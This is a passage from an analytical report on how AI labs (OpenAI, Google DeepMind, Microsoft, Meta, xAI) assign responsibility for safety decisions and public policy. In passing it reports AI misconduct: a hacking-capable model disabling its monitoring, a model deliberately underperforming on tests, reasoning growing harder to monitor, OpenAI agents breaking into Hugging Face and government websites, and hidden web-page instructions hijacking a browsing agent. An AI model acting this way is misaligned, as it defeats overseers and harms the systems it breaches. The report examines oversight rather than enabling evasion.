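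But the risks interact. In the framework's own example, a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. The company could then lose its ability to detect any other danger, including biological ones. The cybersecurity and biology leaders might each judge their own area correctly without noticing that the hacking risk undermined the biological safeguards.

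The framework also lists abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally, including deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and spreading without human help. These don't fit neatly under biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and OpenAI's statement did not identify anyone responsible for them. An alignment team may well cover them, but the weak results from monitoring Astra when it deliberately underperformed show that someone should be clearly responsible for them.

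### Safety inside the research organization

The best argument for the merger is that many safety problems start in training, and only people with access to training can fix them. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to changes at several stages, from its earliest training to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also tested how Astra responded when an automated reviewer blocked an action, and reported that the model never tried to get around the reviewer. A safety department that received the finished model a few weeks before launch could have measured this behavior but done little to produce it.

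Early access also helps staff notice when training makes a model harder to oversee. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Answering that question requires knowing how the models were trained, and researchers may be slow to share that information with an outside department.

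This evidence shows that safety staff need access to training, which a separate department could also have if the company insisted on it. It doesn't show that the July merger improved anything. OpenAI attributed Astra's behavior to "several long-running alignment workstreams", so much of the work probably began under the previous structure.

The argument against the merger is that the managers, Glaese and Chen, have much the same conflict of interest as Kaplan at Anthropic. They are responsible for research progress, and a safety finding can stop their own projects.

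The merger may also hide disagreements from the CEO. If safety and research were separate departments, their heads would take disputes they couldn't resolve to the CEO. Under the current structure, Glaese can settle them herself. The SAG would still review the model before release, but many important choices come earlier. OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is risky enough to review during development, and when to review it. The framework also doesn't require the SAG to approve how OpenAI divides staff and computing power between safety and research.

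A separate department would also have problems. Researchers might treat its staff as inspectors and tell them as little as possible. Its head would presumably still report to a CEO who wants to launch products, so the conflict of interest would remain, but at a higher level of the company. The benefit is that the CEO would have to choose knowingly between safety and launching a product.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is some evidence for the merged structure. The costly hold on its largest reinforcement learning run lasted until August 28, seven weeks after the merger became public. OpenAI also introduced a rule for its monitoring system's most serious alerts, which go to the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

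This rule makes the reporting line less important, because doubt leads to a pause without anyone having to win an argument with a research manager. But it applies to incidents that a monitor can detect, and it leaves open who decides when the work may resume. It doesn't help with slower questions, such as whether a test of biological knowledge is good enough. The long pause is also imperfect evidence, since it followed the Hugging Face breach, which had become public. An ambiguous warning that no outsider knew about would be a harder test of the merged structure.

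OpenAI could get most of the benefits of both designs by keeping the safety staff inside research and letting Jain take evidence directly to the SAG, the CEO and the board committee. It could also bar the CEO from delegating release decisions to research executives. These changes would take little effort and would not reduce anyone's access to models.

### What would settle the question

How often safety staff object to a launch is weak evidence for either theory, because both predict that objections will fall after a merger. If early access works, staff fix problems during training and have less to object to at the end. If the conflict of interest has the stronger effect, they learn that objecting is pointless. Other records would distinguish the two theories much better.

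| What to examine | If early access matters more | If the conflict of interest matters more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems that safety staff find during training | Researchers often change the training in response | Researchers note the problem and usually carry on |
| Ambiguous test results | Grades do not depend on how close the launch is | Grades become more lenient as the launch approaches |
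| Tests by outside evaluators | They seldom find a serious risk that OpenAI missed | They often rate the risk higher than OpenAI did |
| Computing power for safety tests | It holds up when research runs short | Managers cut it first |

OpenAI's internal records of the SAG's work should already contain some of this information. The company could publish how often the group asked for more tests or found safeguards inadequate, and how often the CEO or a delegate decided otherwise, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Drafts of the Capabilities Reports would be even more informative, because they would show whether a grade changed after a research manager saw it.

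To judge whether the reporting line affects safety decisions, it would be better to compare decisions made under the same structure, setting findings that threaten a flagship launch against those that affect only a minor product or a non-urgent experiment. If OpenAI's reviewers demand equally strong evidence of danger in both cases, the reporting line is probably doing little damage. If they demand more when a flagship launch is at stake, the conflict of interest is affecting their judgment. Comparing the months before and after July 2026 would not be enough, because the Hugging Face breach, the first Critical model and the new monitoring system all arrived at about the same time as the merger, and any of them could have made OpenAI more careful.

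## Councils and shared responsibility at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI divide safety decisions among several executives and committees. None has publicly given a single safety officer a power like that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. All four labs belong to companies with other businesses, so lab staff often share the work with lawyers, product reviewers and policy staff elsewhere in the company. Of the four, Google has documented its system best.

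### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and outside partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president of responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from much more powerful future systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it.

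Both councils seem mainly to advise. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described the AGI Safety Council as analyzing risks and recommending safety measures. That December, it said the Responsibility and Safety Council also reviews ethics and safety assessments and watches for new risks. A different body, the Launch Review forum, must approve model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes its senior managers and members of Alphabet's board.

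| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it considers | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King | Research, projects and partnerships | Reviews and advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Legg | Extreme risks from future systems | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not public | New models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations to the board and management |

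Ibrahim, King and Legg could therefore object to a model through their councils without having the formal power to stop it. They may also sit on the Launch Review forum, but Google doesn't identify the members or chair in its description of the forum.

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. That function is probably the Launch Review forum, since the forum approves releases, but the framework doesn't identify it. In the three-sentence governance section, Google DeepMind asserts that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but names no post or committee.

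Version 2.0, which AGORA dates to February 2025, was more specific. It named both councils, along with Google's Trust and Compliance Council, as examples of bodies that would review and approve the response when a model came close to a threshold. The councils may still have this approval role, but Google no longer commits to it in the framework. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of its new lower thresholds and stronger security standard, but called the governance section "thin".

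Version 3.1 took effect in April 2026 and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. It very probably still applied in October, because the company's safety report on a new model that month used the same categories.

### One model's route to release

That October report was about Gemini 4 Argon. Together with the framework, it shows most of the steps between a finished model and a public release.

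Before the first release of a new frontier model, staff compare its abilities with two kinds of threshold. A model at a critical capability level could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping a group with modest resources build a biological weapon. Tracked capability levels, added in version 3.1, are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Independent testers took part in the work on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

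Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, usually consisting of safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. The framework doesn't specify who approves such a change, even though a change could silence a warning without making the model safer.

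Google's assessment of Argon for automated AI research depended heavily on judgment. A model reaches the first critical level once its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Those findings would put Argon below both levels. Google gives no number for its threshold, whereas Anthropic defines its equivalent as a doubling of the normal rate of progress.

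Google also uses its own experience of speeding up research as evidence, reasoning that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into this than it does. That makes sense, because nobody outside Google can see how its researchers use the model. It also means that the researchers whose work the threshold could restrict know most about whether it is near.

If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as the one for cyberattacks, staff have to build and test safeguards. They might monitor users, verify identities, or train the model to refuse, and then check whether testers can get around the refusals. They estimate the remaining risk and add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the release is safe enough. The unnamed governance function then decides whether to accept the risk. For Argon, Google reported on how well its safeguards covered cyberattacks and weapons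 and how well they withstood attempts to bypass them. It also described a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program.

When Google staff estimate the remaining risk, they may take into account that a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires extra approvals when such a comparison plays a major role, but Google's framework does not, so the same body can accept the risk whether the case rests on Google's own safeguards or on a competitor's weaker ones.

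Google then explained the result to the public in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Anca Dragan has led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security researcher. Neither is known to chair either safety council, so the people who answered for Argon in public may not have been the ones who approved it.

Google's account of an earlier release, Gemini 3, has a similar gap. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. It then published a report on "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", but its summary of the process doesn't identify who made that decision.

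### Where the approval rule stops

King described the rule in July 2026, saying that if a model reached a critical level and Google lacked the right safeguards, "then we would not be launching" (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She added that no model had yet reached that level.

Her promise covers launches, but the framework has looser rules for what happens before a launch. For misuse risks, Google has to show that its safeguards are adequate only before an external release. It can use the model internally and keep training it without showing this, provided that security against theft is adequate. For risks from automated research and misalignment, high-risk internal uses also need approval, but further training does not. As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point.

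Google can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. This can apply even to a model that has reached a critical level. Axios reported that Google classed restricted releases in its biosecurity program as low-risk. The exception is useful because researchers working on defenses against a disease may need abilities that Google wouldn't offer to everyone. But "low-risk" is another judgment, and the framework doesn't identify who makes it.

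Once Google has approved a model, the products built on it go through separate reviews. A model that is safe as a chatbot may create new dangers when it can use a web browser, because a malicious page can contain hidden instructions for it. For the version of Gemini that acts inside Chrome, Google added a second model that can veto actions the user didn't intend, and a person must confirm payments. Google's content red team, which looks for ways to misuse the company's systems, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. These reviewers probably know more than either council about how products fail in practice, but they mostly see a model after the decision to build it, and many of their concerns, such as child safety, fall outside the framework.

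### Moving the reviewers around Google

Google has moved its reviewers within the company several times. In early 2024, an ethics review team called Responsible Innovation belonged to the compliance office, part of global affairs. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form.

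Later that year, Google moved other Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. Google wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The company had also recently moved other teams into a central Trust and Safety group. Google said these changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs organization in early September 2026. Some staff feared they would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff worried about losing access, and that Google disputed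 the criticism.

The staff had a good case. Google itself argued in 2024 that these reviewers work better close to the models. Moving them out of the lab frees them from research managers, and so avoids the conflict of interest that OpenAI's merger created. But global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy, and lobbyists have their own reasons to prefer a reassuring assessment. The reviewers now face a different conflict of interest and may see less of the evidence. The move would do less damage if the technical safety researchers stayed in the lab, as Dragan's part in the Argon release suggests they did.

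The timing made the move more worrying because the lab's new leader had strong reasons to want faster releases. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, had replaced Demis Hassabis only weeks earlier. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Several top researchers had left for competitors, and a few employees had publicly resigned over a deal with the Pentagon.

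The move may also have affected the councils. Judging by King's title, most of the 90 people probably reported to her. If so, one co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council now works outside the lab. It isn't clear whether King, Ibrahim and Legg all kept their council posts after the reorganization.

### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, which are among the twelve listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the three companies, Microsoft comes closest to having a single accountable officer. Natasha Crampton has led its Office of Responsible AI since the company set it up in 2019, and was still Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2025. The office is part of the legal and public policy side of the company, under its president, Brad Smith.

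Crampton's office writes Microsoft's internal rules for AI and reviews "sensitive uses". A product team must report a project to the office if the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities (for example, by screening job applicants), cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office then advises the team and can set conditions. After the office reviewed a product that imitates a person's voice, Microsoft limited which customers could use the product and for what. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 such cases since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023.

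These reviews cover how people will use a system. Microsoft handles severe risks from the model itself through a separate process, which it described in its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. Staff test for dangerous abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action. They then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce.

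The framework requires Crampton, as Chief Responsible AI Officer, to review any update to it before Microsoft adopts the change. Her role in a release is less clear, because the framework identifies the officers who decide only by their function. She might be one of those officers, a delegate, or the person who prepares the recommendation.

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who pushed for an independent oversight committee there, has run Microsoft's AI division since 2024. He reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and in November 2025 he set up a team to build superintelligence. Crampton's office is outside his division, so he can't overrule her as her manager. If they couldn't agree about a model, the dispute would have to go to Nadella. OpenAI gave up the advantage of this separation when it merged safety into research.

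Crampton's office did much of its early work on products that used OpenAI's models, when Microsoft could rely on OpenAI to test for the worst dangers during training. Suleyman's division now trains its own large models, so the office needs to know about problems much earlier, and a review that starts when a product team fills in a form may come too late.

Microsoft also kept its central Office of Responsible AI while cutting staff who helped apply its rules. In early 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs, it eliminated its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers turn the company's principles into features. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 members at its peak in 2020 to about seven by the time of the cut. Microsoft pointed to its continued investment in the Office of Responsible AI, but the layoffs left designers with fewer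 people to ask how a rule applied to their product.

### Meta's leadership team

Meta leaves release decisions to a group of leaders it has not identified. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams reviewed the evidence about a model, with help from other specialists where necessary. A leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Meta committed not to release a model with "high" risk, and to stop developing one with "critical" risk, until it had reduced the risk.

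Meta has since published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which applies to newer models such as Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares Muse Spark's safety documents with OpenAI's 2023 documents for GPT-4 and finds the newer ones much more explicit about thresholds, outside evaluations and how a release gets approved. This is an improvement, but outsiders also need to know who carries out these procedures.

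Alexandr Wang is the person most likely to have a large say in Meta's release decisions. Meta hired him as chief AI officer in June 2025, when it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, the data company he had founded. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's most advanced models. It also has its own safety researchers, including a director of alignment, Summer Yue. If Wang belongs to the leadership team that approves releases, he helps judge his own division's work, much as Jared Kaplan does at Anthropic. Unlike Meta, Anthropic has said publicly which office makes that judgment and what it must record.

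Meta broke up its separate Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would let them help develop and use the technology more widely in the company. The change had much the same strengths and weaknesses as OpenAI's later merger.

Meta has been reducing human review in other areas too. In 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for its apps. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. This could work well for minor changes to Instagram if the software recognizes the unusual cases that need a person.

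### What xAI has disclosed

Elon Musk's xAI has disclosed the least about who is responsible for safety. In its August 2025 risk management framework, the company said it would designate "risk owners" for particular dangers, but it didn't identify them or explain whether they could delay a model. The idea is sensible, since a risk owner could be the kind of identifiable person Google's framework lacks.

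xAI's framework relies partly on numerical limits. For example, xAI would accept a model for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A fixed limit leaves less room for self-serving judgment, but this one is so lenient that it would rarely block a release. The public also doesn't know who chose it.

A few safety posts at xAI became public, mostly when people left them. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training. It isn't clear who replaced them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI when it started in 2023, but an outside adviser has no staff there and can't approve a release.

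SpaceX, which Musk also runs, absorbed xAI in February 2026. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has given its engineers or executives a formal role in approving AI models, although an aerospace company's experienced safety engineers and habit of investigating failures could in principle have strengthened xAI's reviews. In practice, Musk is the only person outsiders can hold responsible.

### Committees or one officer

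Committees have an advantage in expertise. Argon's assessment covered topics as different as nerve agents, software flaws and a model's ability to deceive its overseers, and no single person can judge all of that evidence well. On a committee, a biologist can point out that a reassuring test was too easy, and a chief operating officer can add that the proposed safeguard will take six months to build.

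A committee also depends less on any one person. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced on the same day in August 2026 that they were leaving their posts. If one of them had been the only person able to approve a model, Google would have had to replace its main safeguard while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. A council can keep working after it loses a member. OpenAI's repeated changes of preparedness chief show the risk of relying on one post for much of the work.

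The case against committees is that nobody has to answer for the result. Suppose criminals use a Google model in a serious cyberattack, and the safeguards turn out to have had an obvious hole. The co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council could say they only gave advice. The Launch Review forum could say it relied on the safety case, and the researchers who wrote the case could say somebody else accepted the risk, and all of this could be true. The same problem can affect the decision beforehand, because a member with doubts may stay quiet if someone better qualified seems satisfied.

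Secrecy makes a forum even harder to hold accountable. If a named officer approves a bad release, outsiders can examine that person's record and ask whether they should keep the job, but they can't do this with a forum whose members are unknown. They also can't tell whether the forum has ever refused a model, or whether its members tend to be people who need the model to ship.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess twelve companies' frameworks and treat risk governance as a separate dimension from identifying, analyzing and reducing risks. The distinction matters particularly for Google, which has detailed tests but lacks a similarly detailed account of who makes decisions, a gap that better tests wouldn't fix.

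On balance, a committee should examine the evidence and one named executive should sign the decision, with any dissent recorded. The executive would still have the specialists' advice, and could not easily claim later that someone else made the decision. Microsoft's framework, as written, comes closest to this, because specialists make a recommendation and executive officers decide. Google could meet this standard without helping attackers by publishing who chairs the Launch Review forum and whether that person can approve a model over the objections of King's or Legg's council.

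## Executives who speak to governments and the public

The executives who explain a lab's models to lawmakers and reporters usually have no formal role in approving those models, but they control much of what outsiders hear. A head of policy or global affairs represents the company's interests. People in other posts study how AI affects society or advise colleagues on what the company should do. The chief executive does some of all this work and can overrule everyone else who does it.

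Labs rarely write down what these posts may do, so the table describes how people have used them.

| Post | Main task | What the holder says in public | What the holder decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy or global affairs | Get laws the company can live with | The company's official positions | Which bills to back and whom to lobby |
| Research and policy | Study AI's effects on society | Findings, within the company's publishing limits | What to study |
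| Ethics or mission | Advise staff on values and purpose | Mostly personal views | Very little |
| Chief executive | Run the company | Testimony, essays, proposals for new laws | Releases, budgets and senior appointments |

### Global affairs at OpenAI

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and later for Airbnb. In March 2025 he proposed a deal to the federal government, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Labs would voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, review their models, and the government would shield them from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane said the state rules were "not going to be anywhere near as good" as federal ones.

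Congress didn't pass a law along these lines, and Lehane turned to the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the new plan "reverse federalism", in which matching laws in several large states would create a national standard without Congress. He wants the laws to require published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. But he warned states against "mission creep", such as managing major national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts. The difference between the audits he wants states to require and the technical reviews he would leave to federal experts isn't obvious, and his job gives him a reason to define it in OpenAI's favor.

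OpenAI's critics disagree about the value of its new plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often fought the company, told Politico for *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in Illinois. The technology site The Next Web was less impressed, pointing out in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that well-resourced labs already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller companies. Both may be right, since a rule that requires little change from OpenAI today could still stop it from quietly dropping the practice later.

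Much of Lehane's work is openly political. The day before the November 2026 midterm elections, Politico published his memo on the 2028 presidential race, which is reasonable work for a lobbyist but should not be read as a risk assessment. According to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), he compared backing a moratorium on data centers to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. He also cited polling in which 24% of respondents favored a pause in AI development and 53% wanted it to continue with stronger safeguards. One of his five questions for candidates was about safety and human control. The others covered taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China.

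For most of 2026, Lehane also ran OpenAI's communications. The previous chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, had left in January, and OpenAI's first choice to replace her turned the job down in the spring, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). So Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, was also in charge of its press statements when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

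Hazelbaker, that first choice, has since accepted and starts in early December as chief corporate affairs officer. She will report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Her appointment separates the two jobs again, but Brockman has political interests of his own. He has put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI.

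### The policy hires of 2026

OpenAI has hired heavily for this work. In September, Lehane's office added three people to handle state policy, including Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration veteran and daughter of the Senate minority leader, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) connects the hires to the wave of state bills the company faces.

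Some of these executives do not stay long. The Straits Times reported in October that Sanghyun Lee, who led OpenAI's policy work across much of the Asia-Pacific region, was leaving after six months. His territory included Australia, where OpenAI had just apologized for its models' breach of government websites. His departure left Australian officials without a familiar contact at an awkward time, though there is no evidence that the breach caused it.

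OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll in November as senior counselor for national security modernization, two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. He knows what the Army wants to buy and whom to call there. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, 2026).

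OpenAI says Driscoll will advise its leaders on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, and will help its staff understand what security institutions need. That could make the company's products more useful to the Pentagon. Its description of the role doesn't include telling the Pentagon about the products' risks, though Driscoll might be well placed to do that too.

Brad Smith at Microsoft and Joel Kaplan, who took over global affairs at Meta in January 2025, do similar work for companies that have many political problems besides AI. A concession on AI may therefore be part of a larger negotiation over antitrust or child safety.

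### Studying the effects of AI from inside a lab

Miles Brundage's career at OpenAI shows what a person in a research and policy post can achieve without any known power over releases. He joined the policy team as a research scientist, became head of policy research, and then advised executives and the board on "AGI readiness", meaning how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for increasingly capable AI. His teams started OpenAI's program for outside experts to attack its models before launch, and published research on regulation and on the social effects of language models.

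Brundage left in October 2024 and gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he couldn't write about all the topics he considered important. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

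He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he said that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. OpenAI then split up his team, moving the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest to other groups.

In his explanation, Brundage noted that people often dismiss warnings about fast progress as hype when they come from industry. A researcher inside a lab knows more about its newest models than almost anyone outside, but readers discount the findings because the lab pays the researcher's salary. No reporting line can fix this problem. Brundage gave up inside access for credibility, and in January 2026 he launched a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

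OpenAI has since created a broader role. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became head of strategic futures in July 2026 and reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Ball announced the job in *That Untravell'd World* (2026). He remains a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also published the piece. His team works with technical staff, lawyers and the executives on legislative proposals and "internal governance within the lab".

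Someone who helps write OpenAI's internal rules will know where they are weak, which is useful when designing a law, but will also have a reason to propose laws that OpenAI already satisfies. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that decisions about how he speaks in public will be his own and "not directed by my employer". If OpenAI keeps to that, he will have more freedom than Brundage felt he had. That freedom will matter most when he disagrees with a position that Lehane's office is lobbying for.

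OpenAI does publish some uncomfortable ideas about society. *Introducing AI Futures*, an essay from the company, argued that political power has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI can replace those people, a government may need much less consent from the public. A company can approve an essay like this more easily than a study showing that its own product had harmed users.

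### Jack Clark and the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic separates its research on society from its lobbying. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former journalist, led its policy work until March 2026, when the company made him head of public benefit and put him in charge of a new research group, the Anthropic Institute. Sarah Heck, who had run external affairs, took over public policy. Both very probably still hold these posts.

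The institute combines three existing teams. One studies how people use Claude, another studies the economy, and the third, the Frontier Red Team, tests how dangerous Anthropic's models could be in areas such as hacking. Clark therefore oversees some of the technical evidence about risk as well as the research on society, and he is one of the company's best-known public voices. No other post outside the CEO's office comes closer to combining technical oversight, policy and public accountability, though he has no formal role in approving a Risk Report.

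The separation should help, because an economist who finds that Claude is displacing junior programmers doesn't have to clear the result with a manager who is rewarded for good relations with Congress. But the institute is part of Anthropic, which funds it and can presumably restrict what it publishes. Clark is one of the co-founders who will control the special voting share, so he has a large personal stake in how the public sees Anthropic.

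Clark has kept writing his own newsletter. In August, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) described an AI system called Locus that trains other models to perform better. Running on Anthropic's Opus 5, Locus scored 44.7% on a test of this ability, compared with 9.9% for an Anthropic model in September 2025. Anthropic's safety policy covers the danger of AI that improves AI, so Clark was publicizing evidence that a risk from his own company's products is growing.

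Opponents still treat such warnings as lobbying. When Clark published an essay in October 2025 about his fear of what AI might become, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Moving Clark out of the policy job may weaken that accusation slightly, but it is unlikely to change the minds of people who already believe it.

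### Ethics and mission posts

Joshua Achiam's job at OpenAI was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. He had joined as an intern in 2017 and worked on safety research. In September 2024, Altman asked him to build a mission alignment team, which also took on some of Brundage's projects. The team stayed small, and OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to Leiphone's *OpenAI 权力洗牌*, a Chinese news report. Achiam then became chief futurist and announced in July that he was leaving.

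He had a reputation for objecting. According to Leiphone, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Musk at a 2018 meeting whether developing AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety. Musk called him a jackass, and his colleagues gave him a golden jackass trophy.

Achiam also objected in public while he held the mission post. In October 2025, Calvin revealed that OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind Encode. Achiam had no power to withdraw the subpoena, but he wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. He kept his job for several more months, which suggests OpenAI tolerated some dissent.

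Leiphone cites analysts who saw Achiam's futurist title as a disguised demotion. He lost his team, but calling it a demotion may overstate the change, since there is little sign that he ever had power over releases.

Chloe Bakalar joined OpenAI as head of AI ethics in August 2025, after six years at Meta, and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»* (Rosner-Uddin and Criddle, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times report, describes her as the company's only dedicated ethicist. She worked on how to develop models ethically, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. OpenAI had not replaced her by August 2026.

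A spokesperson said that no one person or team at OpenAI is responsible for ethics, and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar had also said at a conference that no AI company should rely on a single person as its ethical center. But she wanted other staff to share the work she led, while OpenAI used the same principle to explain why her departure didn't matter much.

Spreading responsibility for ethics across many teams can work for everyday choices, such as how a chatbot should respond to a grieving user. It works less well when the teams share the same incentive. If a more flattering chatbot keeps users talking for longer, everyone building it has a reason to see flattery as harmless, so the lab needs someone whose job is to challenge that view.

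OpenAI's record with these posts is poor. Mission alignment lasted about 17 months, the chief futurist about five, and the head of ethics less than a year. Each post depended heavily on one person, and OpenAI could end it without changing any published policy. The advisers had little time to build influence, though this doesn't prove that the company ignored them.

### The chief executive as witness and essayist

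A CEO's public position can change considerably, as Altman's has on AI regulation. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By the summer of 2026 he was proposing a US-led international forum that would set standards and share technology with the countries and companies that followed its rules.

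Each position may have been sincere, because the technology and the politics changed. But the positions also followed OpenAI's interests fairly closely. In 2023 the company was ahead and had few paying customers to lose, and by 2025 a licensing delay could have cost it a great deal.

Dario Amodei makes his case mainly in long essays. In June 2026, he and Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI's federal plan, published eight days earlier, doesn't give the government's evaluator that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats this as the central difference between the two. OpenAI later moved closer to Anthropic in its rhetoric, calling in a statement after Astra for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

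When an executive testifies, senators can ask follow-up questions, and lying to Congress is a crime. An executive writing an essay chooses the subject and can leave out whatever is awkward. But an essay also gives Amodei room to explain reasoning that would not fit into a five-minute exchange with a senator.

A CEO's words also matter more than a policy chief's because the CEO can act on them. Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic was holding back new models, whereas an essay by Heck saying that Anthropic ought to pause would have been only an opinion.

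### Disclosing a risk while opposing a rule

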